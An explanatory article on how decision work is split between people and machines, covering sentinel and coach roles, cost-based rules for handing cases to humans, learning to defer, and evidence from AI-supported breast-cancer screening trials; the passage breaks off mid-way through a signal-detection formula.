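# Sequential and cyclic division of labour between humans and machines in decision-making

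## The two arrangements and the framework they come from

Many decisions now involve both a person and a machine. Software scores a loan application and a bank officer approves it, or a program marks a shadow on a scan and a radiologist decides what it is. The division of labour between them determines which one handles which cases or steps, in what order, and which one has authority, the right to make the decision that takes effect. It also covers handovers, in which a single case, or authority over a whole run of cases, passes from machine to person or back. Psychologists and engineers have studied how to divide this work since the 1950s, at first for air traffic control and remote-controlled vehicles and later for business decisions.

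In a sequential arrangement, the machine does the routine work and a person steps in at set points or when something falls outside the machine's capacity. On a driverless metro line, for example, software starts, stops and spaces the trains on a fixed track and timetable. A controller in an operations room watches the line and takes over when a passenger falls onto the track or a door sensor gives readings that make no sense. The controller is a sentinel, a person who watches for events the machine cannot handle and intervenes. The job requires situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A controller without it has to work out the situation while the trains are moving.

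Office software can work in a similar way. In *Do's and Don'ts for Human and Digital Worker Integration*, Muthusamy, Unuvar and colleagues (2020) describe a program that makes a decision, notifies a person and then acts within a set time unless the person cancels. Their second safeguard is an alert sent when the quality of the program's decisions crosses a risk limit. They advise firms to try the program on low-value or low-risk cases first.

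In a cyclic arrangement, authority moves repeatedly between person and machine, and what happens in one round changes the next. An online bookshop might let software choose the titles for its weekly newsletter. An editor looks at what sold, sets the software to stop offering sequels to people who never bought the first volume, and adds a category for local authors. In the week of a big literary prize, she picks the titles herself, and her picks become examples for the software when it resumes choosing. She acts as a coach, monitoring outcomes and training the machine with new parameters and examples. No single newsletter can do much harm, so she can let the software get some of them wrong.

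### Openness and risk

The pairing of these two arrangements comes from *Designing AI Systems With Human-Machine Teams*, a 2020 article for managers by Saenz, Revilla and Simón. Saenz directs a research initiative on digital supply chains at MIT; Revilla and Simón teach operations and people management at IE Business School in Madrid. They argue that companies bring in AI without a clear idea of how it will connect with the people already doing the work, and that firms underrate what people add, especially in framing a decision, which means deciding what question to answer. They ask managers to assess two features of a decision process before designing a system for it.

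The first is openness. In a closed process, the designers know all the relevant variables and have fixed the rules for framing the decision in advance. In an open process, some problems are ill-defined and some variables are unknown beforehand, such as the terms a supplier will want or how it will behave, so whoever decides has to gather more information, often from several sources. One programme can contain both kinds of process. Intel wanted AI to help it assess and manage more than 19,000 suppliers, and expected the machine to handle most of the analysis easily. Judging whether a given supplier was trustworthy was the open part. For that, Saenz and colleagues want what they call substantive rationality, roughly a person's judgement of what matters in the particular case, to supplement an algorithm's formal rationality.

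Nor does a task sit permanently on one side. The authors treat automatic translation as closed, because it rests on preset rules of grammar and meaning, and as open where the system has to learn from context how experts handle a particular situation. (Preset rules were already a dated description in 2020, when the leading translation systems learned from large collections of translated text.)

Risk is the severity of a bad decision's consequences, weighed with how likely they are. The damage may be physical, financial or reputational. A firm might tolerate a grave danger if its chance is small, and might refuse a minor one that occurs all the time. The authors offer no formula, but the natural reading is an expected loss:

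R = p × L

where p is the chance that a decision goes wrong and L is the loss if it does. An error that costs $1 million and strikes once in a million decisions has an expected loss of $1 per decision. An error that costs $50 and strikes once in ten has an expected loss of $5, so on this measure the petty error is the riskier one. The single number does hide something that matters to a sentinel. A person guarding against the $50 error gets practice every day, while a person guarding against the $1 million error may never see one.

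### The four cells

Crossing the two features gives four cells, each with its own arrangement and its own role for the person.

| Process | Arrangement | Person's role | Example given in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, low-risk | Machine-based | Foreman: supervises, changes things only when necessary | GreyOrange's warehouse vehicles |
| Closed, high-risk | Sequential | Sentinel: watches and intervenes | Amazon's delivery drones |
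| Open, low-risk | Cyclic | Coach: monitors outcomes and trains | Qoints's choice of influencers |
| Open, high-risk | Human-based | Companion: works with the machine as a peer and keeps final authority | Radiology centres |

GreyOrange makes autonomous guided vehicles for warehouses. Its engineers know the variables (location, speed, type of product) and how they relate, so the vehicles can have decision-making authority. The warehouse operator needs little situational awareness and adjusts the system only occasionally, to make it more efficient. Since mistakes are visible and have minor consequences, Saenz and colleagues see no need for transparency, and person and machine need to exchange information only for audits.

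When the stakes are higher, the human acts as a sentinel rather than a foreman. Amazon was at that time working out how drones and people should divide the last mile of delivery. It planned that drones might fly largely on their own in thinly populated areas, while over dense areas humans would provide support at any hint of danger. The system would record each intervention so that it could learn from it. No results were reported with the plan. Drone delivery is also an awkward example of a closed process, which by definition is one whose designers have considered every relevant variable. If they had, there would be no unplanned contingencies for a sentinel to catch, and they are unlikely to have listed every variable in the air above a city, where there are kites, cranes and gusts. The definition makes better sense as a matter of degree, with rules covering nearly all cases and the sentinel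 handling the rest. Such jobs were becoming more common long before drones. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes operators who have a great deal of responsibility and almost nothing to do.

Qoints, a digital marketing agency in Toronto, used machine learning to find the social media influencers who would best promote a given product, aiming to teach the system to predict how much engagement each would bring. In an open, low-risk process like this, a firm has wide latitude to shift authority between humans and the machine in either direction, and the coach supplies new parameters and improves the system's performance.

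In radiology, the algorithm looks for irregularities in patterns of data and in 3D images, and a team of people and machines then analyses them more deeply. The stored data may support an educated guess. But many influences on a person's health are hard to encode, and a wrong guess can do serious harm, so the expert stays closely informed and makes the final decision. The authors describe this relationship as long-term and between peers, which seems slightly at odds with giving the expert final authority.

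### The four capabilities

Each cell calls for a different mix of what Saenz and colleagues call teaming capabilities. One of these, interoperability, is the ability of person and machine to share the right information and analysis when the work requires it. This includes the machine's ability to specify what role the person should play. A metro system would fall short here if it raised an alarm without indicating whether the controller should stop a train or only check a camera.

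Authority balance concerns which side has final control, and when. When risk is low, it may be enough to control the outcome, even if some operations go badly and someone repairs them later. When risk is high, the response may have to be immediate. Under the framework, the system itself could also revise who holds authority, to prevent an action that would endanger people or assets. This complicates the idea of a person supervising a machine, because the machine could take authority away from the supervisor.

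Transparency is needed in both directions. The person needs to know which variables, rules and performance parameters the algorithm uses, and the machine needs to register which decisions the person may make so that it can incorporate them into its learning. A sentinel needs enough transparency to know when to step in, a coach may need a high degree of it, and a companion needs to understand the reasons behind each decision.

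In mutual learning, the machine changes through what people do and people change through what the machine does. The machine can learn by analysing the decisions people make, or experts can train it with their intuition. In the framework, people can also gain insights from algorithms, but the account of this is much briefer and leaves open how it happens or how a firm would notice if it did not.

The authors are inconsistent about where mutual learning matters most. They write that the need for interaction is greatest where complexity and risk are both high, which is the companion's cell, and that interaction there becomes a reciprocal learning relationship. The coach's title suggests constant teaching, but as long as the system runs smoothly, the coach monitors outcomes without intervening, which is hard to distinguish from the foreman's job. The Qoints example shows people teaching a system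 to predict better, but it does not show authority moving back and forth or a marketer learning anything from the machine.

The two claims are compatible if one separates the need to learn from the harm that learning can cause. The need is greater when risk is high, since every case deserves a careful exchange between expert and machine. Learning by trial is easier to accept when risk is low, because the mistakes it requires do less harm. A marketing agency can back a hundred wrong influencers to find out where its system fails, but a hospital cannot let a system misread a hundred scans for the same purpose. On this reading, the companion and the machine learn from each other by discussing cases, while the coach and the machine learn by letting a policy run and revising it. Saenz and her co-authors do not draw this distinction themselves.

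Their framework is based on more than 20 case studies across industries and their experience of studying AI projects. They do not present the cases one by one, and they report no measured comparison of the cells. For the companies they name, they cite mostly press sources: a business wire for GreyOrange, the BBC for Amazon, a technology news site for Qoints, and a trade magazine for radiology. Case studies can show that a firm with a closed, high-risk process used a sentinel and was content with the result, but not that a coach would have done worse in the same firm. Showing that would require running the same process under both arrangements, and they turned to an experiment, in retail, only later. Other researchers have proposed different ways of sorting processes. The article does not test its four cells, which are best treated as a sensible hypothesis about which arrangement suits which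 process.

### Dividing work by comparative strength, and other ways

An older approach divides work by who is better at what. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared people and machines in eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list. They judged people better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, computing and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving people the rest. Fitts and colleagues also considered automatic control with a human monitor, which is close to the sequential arrangement, but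 judged monitoring to be among the worst tasks for keeping a person alert. As a rule, they preferred to have machines monitor people. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list as capturing the main regularity in what designers automate. They also record the common complaint that it ignores shifts of a task between person and machine during the work, and Fitts's own later view that the effort was "trivial and somewhat misleading". Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied control by degree of automation, and the ten-level scale named after them runs from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without regard to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed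 the scale so that a designer could set one level for gathering information and another for deciding. Muthusamy and colleagues summarise the scale as one where the machine makes recommendations at levels two to four and carries them out, under less and less human oversight, from level five upwards.

One reason to combine a person with a machine is that each is better at different tasks. The organisation scholar Phanish Puranam pointed out in 2021 that a pair can also gain when both do the same task, even if neither is clearly better at it. Two forecasters, unlike two carpenters making tables, can average their results, and their errors may partly cancel. Puranam therefore sorts divisions of labour by whether person and machine work in sequence or in parallel, and by whether they specialise. In sequence, one side's output feeds the other, and only the last output bears directly on the final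 decision. In parallel, both outputs do. These two distinctions give four possible arrangements for a pair such as an analyst and an algorithm judging shares.

| | Specialised (different tasks) | Not specialised (same task) |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | The algorithm narrows the market to fifty shares and the analyst chooses among them | The algorithm rates a share, and the analyst sees the rating, judges the same share and decides |
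| In parallel | The algorithm scores the accounts, the analyst scores the management, and a formula adds the scores | Each forecasts the share's return and a formula averages the forecasts |

A little statistics shows when averaging pays. Suppose that neither forecaster leans high or low, that their errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and that the errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average's error is then

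(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂) / 4.

If the two forecasters are equally good, each with standard deviation s, the variance of their average is s²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when their errors are independent and leaves it unchanged when they are perfectly correlated. If the second forecaster is worse by a factor r = s₂/s₁, the average still beats the better forecaster as long as r² + 2ρr < 3. With independent errors, the pair gains even if the weaker partner's typical error is up to 1.7 times the stronger one's; at a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3. Such a gain is an instance of complementarity, in which person and machine together outperform the better of the two alone. A pair has less information to combine in yes-or-no decisions, where two votes either agree or tie, and a tie needs a rule about who prevails.

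Puranam's terms overlap with those of Saenz and colleagues but do not match them. An editor who checks every article a machine drafts works in sequence with the machine, but she is not a sentinel, because she sees every case. The sequential arrangement is narrower than working in sequence, because it divides the work by case. The machine handles routine cases and the person handles exceptions. In a cyclic arrangement, the sequence repeats, and each side's output becomes an input to the other's next decision.

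His second typology concerns learning, which he defines as a change in beliefs or behaviour that follows from experience. The change need not be an improvement. Learning is isolated when each side receives feedback on its own decisions and sees nothing of the other's work. It is coupled when the feedback one side receives depends on what the other did, as when a client judges a whole research report without separating the analyst's chapters from the algorithm's. It is vicarious when one side can learn from the other's experience by seeing its inputs, its reasoning, its decisions or the feedback on them. Coupled and vicarious learning can occur together, and both ways a machine learns from people in the 2020 framework are vicarious.

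A characteristic failure of coupled learning is what researchers call superstitious learning, in which a decision-maker changes something that was right, or keeps something that was wrong, because the shared result was misleading. Suppose the analyst and the algorithm are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently, and the research report succeeds only when both are right. The report then fails 36 per cent of the time, including the 16 per cent when the analyst is right and the algorithm is wrong. An analyst who revises her method after every failure therefore abandons a sound judgement in four cases out of nine. Earlier models of learning in organisations suggest that letting the two see each other's work reduces the problem when they work in parallel, and that keeping the same partners together reduces it when they work in sequence.

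Isolated learners can also shape each other without intending to. Puranam gives the example of two bank officers who handle mortgage applications one after the other. They never speak and each gets separate feedback, but what the second officer can learn depends on what the first does with the applications. If a machine comes first and a sentinel second, the sentinel learns the job from the cases the machine hands over. A sentinel who receives only strange cases may become good at those but have little sense of what is ordinary, which makes it harder to notice a strange case that the machine has failed to hand over.

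## When the machine should hand a case to a person

The machine's handover rule determines which cases a sentinel sees. The simplest rule compares the expected cost of letting the machine decide with that of asking a person. Suppose the machine attaches a confidence p to each decision, the probability that the decision is right. (In the formula for risk above, p was the probability of a wrong decision, which is now 1 − p.) An error costs L, whoever makes it. A person's review costs c, and the person errs at a rate e.

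If the machine decides, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If the person decides, the cost is c for the review plus an expected loss of eL. A handover is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c + eL,

or, after dividing by L and rearranging, when

p < 1 − e − c/L.

Suppose a review costs $5 and the reviewer gets 2 per cent of cases wrong. If an error costs $1,000, the machine should hand over any case in which its confidence is below 1 − 0.02 − 5/1,000 = 0.975. If an error costs $10, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 5/10 = 0.48. When the machine is 90 per cent sure and an error costs $1,000, the expected cost is $100 if the machine decides and $25 if the person does, so the case should go to the person. When an error costs $10, the expected costs are $1 and $5.20, so the machine should keep the case.

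In a yes-or-no decision, the machine can always choose the likelier answer, so its confidence never falls below 0.5 and cannot reach a threshold of 0.48. A firm whose costs give that threshold has no use for a sentinel, while a firm with $1,000 at stake should have a sentinel review every case where the machine's confidence is below 0.975. Saenz and colleagues used case studies to assign a foreman to low-risk closed processes and a sentinel to high-risk ones, and the costs here lead to the same split.

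High stakes justify only so many handovers, though. As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards 1 − e, which is 0.98 in this example, but never passes it. A machine that is 99 per cent sure should therefore not give the case to a person who is right 98 per cent of the time, however serious an error would be. Greater danger is a reason to give a person more of the decision only where the person is more accurate than the machine on the cases in question.

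The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for missing a cancer, 10 for calling a healthy woman back for tests and 5 for a radiologist's review. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the radiologist never errs. If the machine estimates the chance of cancer at q, clearing the woman has an expected loss of 1,000q and recalling her has an expected loss of 10(1 − q). A review is worthwhile when both exceed 5, which happens when q lies between 0.005 and 0.5. A scan with q = 0.01 therefore goes to the radiologist, even though the machine's estimate gives the woman a 99 per cent chance of being healthy.

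The person's error rate, e, also varies from case to case. A reviewer who errs on 2 per cent of scans overall might err on 15 per cent of blurred ones. For a blurred scan with $1,000 at stake, the person's decision costs $155, so a machine that is 90 per cent sure should keep the case. The value of e should therefore come from the cases the person actually receives. A sentinel who has waited for hours may make more errors on those cases than in a test under good conditions.

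### Why the rule needs a closed process

The rule works only if the machine is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in nine out of ten of the cases to which it assigns a confidence of 0.9. Suppose a machine assigns 0.98 to a kind of case that it gets right only 90 per cent of the time. With $1,000 at stake, it calculates an expected loss of $20 and keeps each case, because handing it to a person would cost $25. The true expected loss is $100, but the error can't be detected from the machine's confidence alone.

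Checking calibration takes a lot of data when the threshold is high. To distinguish a machine that is right 98 per cent of the time from one that is right 97.5 per cent, a firm needs roughly 3,000 cases at that level of confidence, with known outcomes. (At that size, the half-point gap equals two standard errors.) A closed process can supply them, because its variables stay the same from one month to the next and past cases are therefore a fair guide to future ones.

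In an open process, the machine's confidence scores may not be reliable. A machine that rates suppliers might be well calibrated on ten years of records and then have to rate a supplier whose home country has just come under sanctions. Its confidence is based on the old pattern, and a neural network can give a very high confidence score to an input unlike anything in its training data. Average calibration can also hide the problem. Suppose the machine gives a score of 0.98 to each of a hundred cases, five of which are of an unfamiliar type. If it is right on 99.5 per cent of the ordinary cases and 70 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, it still averages 98 per cent. The rule leaves all hundred with the machine, although each of the five unfamiliar cases carries an expected loss of $300.

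Engineers can add a second test that hands a case to a person if it looks unlike the training data, however confident the machine is. This test can catch cases that are unusual in the variables the machine records, but not those that are unusual only in a variable it lacks, such as the sanctions.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles because it had misclassified sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces, judged a real attack unlikely, partly because there were so few missiles. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* retells the story and suggests that systems can refer cases to a person when they are uncertain. But this works only if the system's uncertainty rises in unusual cases. Petrov was useful because the alarm came to him however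 certain the system was, and because he could consider factors that were not in the satellite data.

Breast-screening software provides a milder example from ordinary use. Transpara, a program that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, is set up so that each score should cover about a tenth of examinations. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, when the program was used in Sweden, the lowest score covered 21.0 per cent of examinations and the highest 7.2 per cent. A cut-off chosen on one population can therefore select a different share of cases in another, though these figures do not prove that the scores misjudged any woman's risk. A clinic that had planned extra attention for scans with the highest score, expecting them to make up a tenth of the total, would have overestimated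 the work by more than a third.

Researchers ran Google's mammography system live at 12 sites in the British National Health Service, on 9,266 cases, without letting it influence anyone's care. On 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, the system had found more cancers than the first human reader, with slightly lower specificity. But the data shifted in live use, and the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They had to do this even though mammography is about as closed as a medical process gets, with standard views and a single question.

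### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule has a long history. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a version of it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, the field that includes the machine reading of printed characters. Chow gave the machine a third choice besides right and wrong answers, which was to reject the case and give no answer. With correct answers costing nothing, the best policy is to reject whenever

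p < 1 − t, where t = c/L.

This is the handover rule with e set to zero. Whoever picks up the rejected case appears only as a fixed cost.

Chow also described how errors and rejections trade off. Under the best policy, the machine's probability of error on a borderline case is exactly t. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $1,000, that probability is 1 in 200. Lowering t slightly therefore prevents about t errors for each extra rejection, so a designer can work out the machine's error rate from its rejections, without knowing the right answers. These results assume that the machine's probabilities are correct.

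The reject option adds a threshold to a finished machine. Learning to defer trains the machine and the handover rule together, using data on where the person errs. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced the idea under that name. The advantage is that the machine need not be good at everything. For example, half of all scans might be of type A and half of type B, with a radiologist who is right on 99 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B. A machine trained on its own for accuracy on both types might reach 85 per cent on each. Giving A to the radiologist and B to the machine would then yield 92 per cent overall. A machine trained to work with the radiologist could reach 92 per cent on B while falling to 60 per cent on A. The pair would then get 95.5 per cent right, although this machine on its own would manage only 76 per cent.

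The training objective puts a price on each possible outcome. For each past case, let x be the information the machine receives, y the right answer, f(x) the machine's answer and m the person's. Let r(x) be 1 if the rule hands the case over and 0 if it does not. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a survey of the field, call r a gating function and write the loss of the whole system as the machine's loss where the machine acts plus the person's loss where the person acts. With the costs used above, that is

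(1 − r(x)) · L · [f(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · (c + L · [m ≠ y]),

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the f and r that make the average of this quantity over all cases as small as possible. With perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the best r is the handover rule again, except that the person's error rate now depends on the case: hand over when p(x) < 1 − e(x) − c/L.

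Computers cannot minimise that expression efficiently in most realistic settings. An answer is either right or wrong, so a small change to the machine usually leaves the loss unchanged, which gives training methods no slope to follow. Researchers therefore substitute a smooth function, called a surrogate loss, whose minimum leads to the same or nearly the same decisions. As Punzi and colleagues note, finding a suitable one is not straightforward, and the choice depends on the task.

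Mozannar and Sontag found an influential one in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They treated "defer" as one more answer the machine could give, alongside the ordinary labels. The machine spreads a total score of 1 over all these options. If g(y) is the score it gives the right label and g(defer) the score it gives to deferring, the loss for a case in the simplest version, where a review costs nothing, is

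−log g(y) − [m = y] · log g(defer).

Training always rewards a higher score for the right label, but it rewards a higher score for deferring only on cases the person got right. The scores that do best on average are therefore proportional to the probability of each label and, for deferring, to the probability a(x) that the person is right. Deferring gets the highest score exactly when a(x) is greater than the probability of the most likely label, that is, when p(x) < 1 − e(x), which is the handover rule with c = 0. This guarantee assumes plentiful data and a model flexible enough to fit them.

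The method needs more data than ordinary training. Besides inputs and right answers, it needs the person's own decisions on the same cases, made without the machine's help, and enough cases to include some mistakes. A radiologist who errs on 2 per cent of scans makes about 20 errors in 1,000, which gives the classifier few examples of the scans that confuse her. Company records often lack part of this information. A bank, for example, finds out whether a borrower repays only if it granted the loan. Once the system is running, the person sees only the cases it hands over, so the evidence about how she would do on the others becomes outdated. One remedy is to send her a small random sample of the cases the machine would otherwise keep, though this adds some unnecessary reviews.

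Real organisations also have several experts, each with limited time. A case should go to the expert with the lowest c + eL, calculated from that person's fee and error rate on the case. When an error costs $1,000, a junior who costs $5 and errs on 4 per cent of cases is cheaper overall than a senior who costs $40 and errs on 1 per cent ($45 against $50), but the senior is cheaper when an error costs $10,000 ($140 against $405). In *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (2025), Montreuil and colleagues extended learning to defer so that a case can go to several experts at once, with the number depending on the case.

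If the rule hands over more cases than people can review, the best policy is to hand over those with the largest expected saving until the reviewers run out of time. This is equivalent to adding a surcharge to the review cost, c. In the $1,000 example, a surcharge of $45 lowers the threshold from 0.975 to 0.93, so on a busy day the machine keeps cases that would have gone to a person on a quiet one. The method in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) lets the designer control what share of the work goes to each expert and to the machine. It also estimates the missing decisions of experts who have labelled only some of the training cases.

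The rule is harder to apply when the data change, because either p(x) or e(x) can go out of date. New scanners may alter p(x), and a new member of staff alters e(x). Punzi and colleagues list shifts in the data among the main things that human overseers should monitor, because these shifts, unlike isolated oddities, cause consistent failures that a designer can anticipate. A deferring system that keeps using an outdated estimate of its own accuracy will not hand over to a person the cases that would reveal the change.

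### The MASAI trial

Breast-cancer screening is the main field test of using risk scores to decide which cases a machine hands to a person. It suits such a test because programmes take the same kind of image of very many women, and biopsies and cancer registries eventually show, in most cases, who had cancer. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all are normal. Two readers catch more cancers than one, but radiologists are in short supply.

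MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a randomised trial within the Swedish national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by the AI software Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans with a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read scans with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists displayed after first looking at the scan without them. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When the software failed to process a scan, which happened 342 times, two radiologists read it as in standard screening.

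The sixteen radiologists read scans from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. They knew which group they were reading because the scores were on the screen, but the women did not know which group they were in.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial's workload and the cancers found. The main outcome took longer because it concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported those results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

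| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2 per cent, mainly because only 7.2 per cent of the scans in the AI group had a score of 10. Nobody timed the radiologists, but Lång and colleagues estimated from data on the first 80,000 women that the reduction saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming a rate of 50 scans an hour.

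Detection rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent). Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. There were also 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Some never would, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues point out that about half of this increase was of the most aggressive grade, and that the least aggressive grade did not increase.

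The trial did not show that AI support lowered the rate of interval cancers, although the raw count was lower in the AI group. The trial's designers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met that test. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer interval cancers in the AI group that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), but they present these figures as descriptive.

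The rise in sensitivity needs similar care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 would not have come to light within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them earlier may have spared women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused trouble. Both kinds raise the sensitivity figure equally. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish them, since finding cancers early ought to leave fewer for the next round.

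One hospital unit read all the mammograms, with one make of mammography machine, one AI program and mostly experienced radiologists. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun introducing AI-supported screening, so less experienced units will find out how far the results apply to them.

### Scans that nobody reads

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan and made every decision to recall. The software's score determined whether one radiologist or two read the scan, so the trial tests a rule for adding a second reader, not a machine that decides alone. The trial also combined that rule with showing readers the software's marks and scores, so it cannot show how much of the extra detection came from each. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the readers, and expected them to be more alert with high-risk scans and slower to raise false alarms with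 low-risk ones. The radiologists did not simply follow the software, and recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women it ranked in the top 1 per cent for risk.

Lång and colleagues' post hoc analysis of the AI group among the first 80,000 women gives an idea of the conditions under which a true handover rule would operate.

| Risk score | Scans | Recalls | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
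| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

If the machine had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7, radiologists would have been spared some 30,000 readings and 253 healthy women would have avoided a recall, but screening would have missed six of 244 cancers. Under the handover rule, and ignoring false alarms, it is worth having radiologists read those scans if a missed cancer costs more than about 5,000 times as much as a reading. At $5 a reading, that is $25,000, and few people would put the cost of a missed cancer lower. At a score of 10, the break-even point is $70. Counting the cost of false alarms would weaken the case for human reading and might change the answer for the lowest scores.

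The table leaves out symptoms that the women reported themselves, such as a lump. Software that analyses only the image has no access to these reports, which led to 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores from 1 to 9. Even in this closed process, if a machine cleared scans by itself, women would need another way to tell a doctor about their symptoms.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a larger German study, is more relevant to the question. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the scans in pairs. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged 56.7 per cent of scans as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that prompted a radiologist to look again at a scan they had judged unsuspicious if the software rated it highly suspicious.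 This is an example of machines monitoring people, which Fitts and colleagues had preferred to people monitoring machines. Accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the scans in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal.

Detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were similar. Despite the study's size, these figures deserve less weight than MASAI's, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software and used it more often for scans that it rated normal. Before statistical adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group had clearly more recalls (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), so much of the apparent benefit depends on the adjustment. A placebo comparison showed no sign of remaining bias, but its margin of error was wide. In situ cancers accounted for more than half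 of the increase in detection. Some of the authors work for Vara.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 per cent lower. The calculation counts a cancer as missed only if a radiologist had found it in a tagged scan, and the tag may have made radiologists less watchful. In the control group, where radiologists did not see the tag, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 scans that the software rated normal, or about one in 4,300. In the AI group they found about one in 7,700. The numbers of cancers are small and the groups differ in other ways, but the calculation could easily understate how many cancers would be missed if nobody read these scans.

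In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested a partly automated workflow in a prospective trial. They applied two strategies in parallel to the scans of 31,301 women. One was standard reading by two radiologists. In the other, AI removed low-risk scans from human reading and supported the reading of the rest. The AI strategy cut the workload by 63.6 per cent and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also raised recalls by 14.8 per cent and failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. The additional cancers and recalls came from ordinary digital mammography, while both rates stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast. Every woman's scan also went through the standard reading, so no woman depended on the machine alone.

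## Whether the sentinel notices and acts in time

When a machine handles the routine cases alone, the person contributes only in the few that go wrong. The sentinel has to detect that something is wrong, understand what it is and act before it does harm. All three steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. A metro controller who notices 90 per cent of dangerous faults, correctly diagnoses 90 per cent of those and acts in time on 80 per cent of those she diagnoses will prevent 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 per cent, of the accidents these faults would cause.

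### Detecting a rare event

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s, separates a person's sensitivity (how well she can tell a fault from normal running) from her response criterion (how much evidence she wants before she reports one). In the model, every event leaves an impression of some strength. Impressions from normal events and from faults follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres lie a distance d′ apart. She reports a fault when the impression is stronger than her criterion. If H is the share of faults she reports and F is the share of normal events she wrongly reports, then

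d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations and c is the position of the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A controller who reports 84 per cent of faults and 16 per cent of normal events has d′ = 2 and c = 0. If she becomes stricter and moves to c = 1, she reports only 50 per cent of faults and 2 per cent of normal events, although her eyesight and knowledge are the same as before.

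The best criterion depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. If π is the share of events that are faults, the lowest expected cost comes from setting

c = ln[((1 − π)/π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′.

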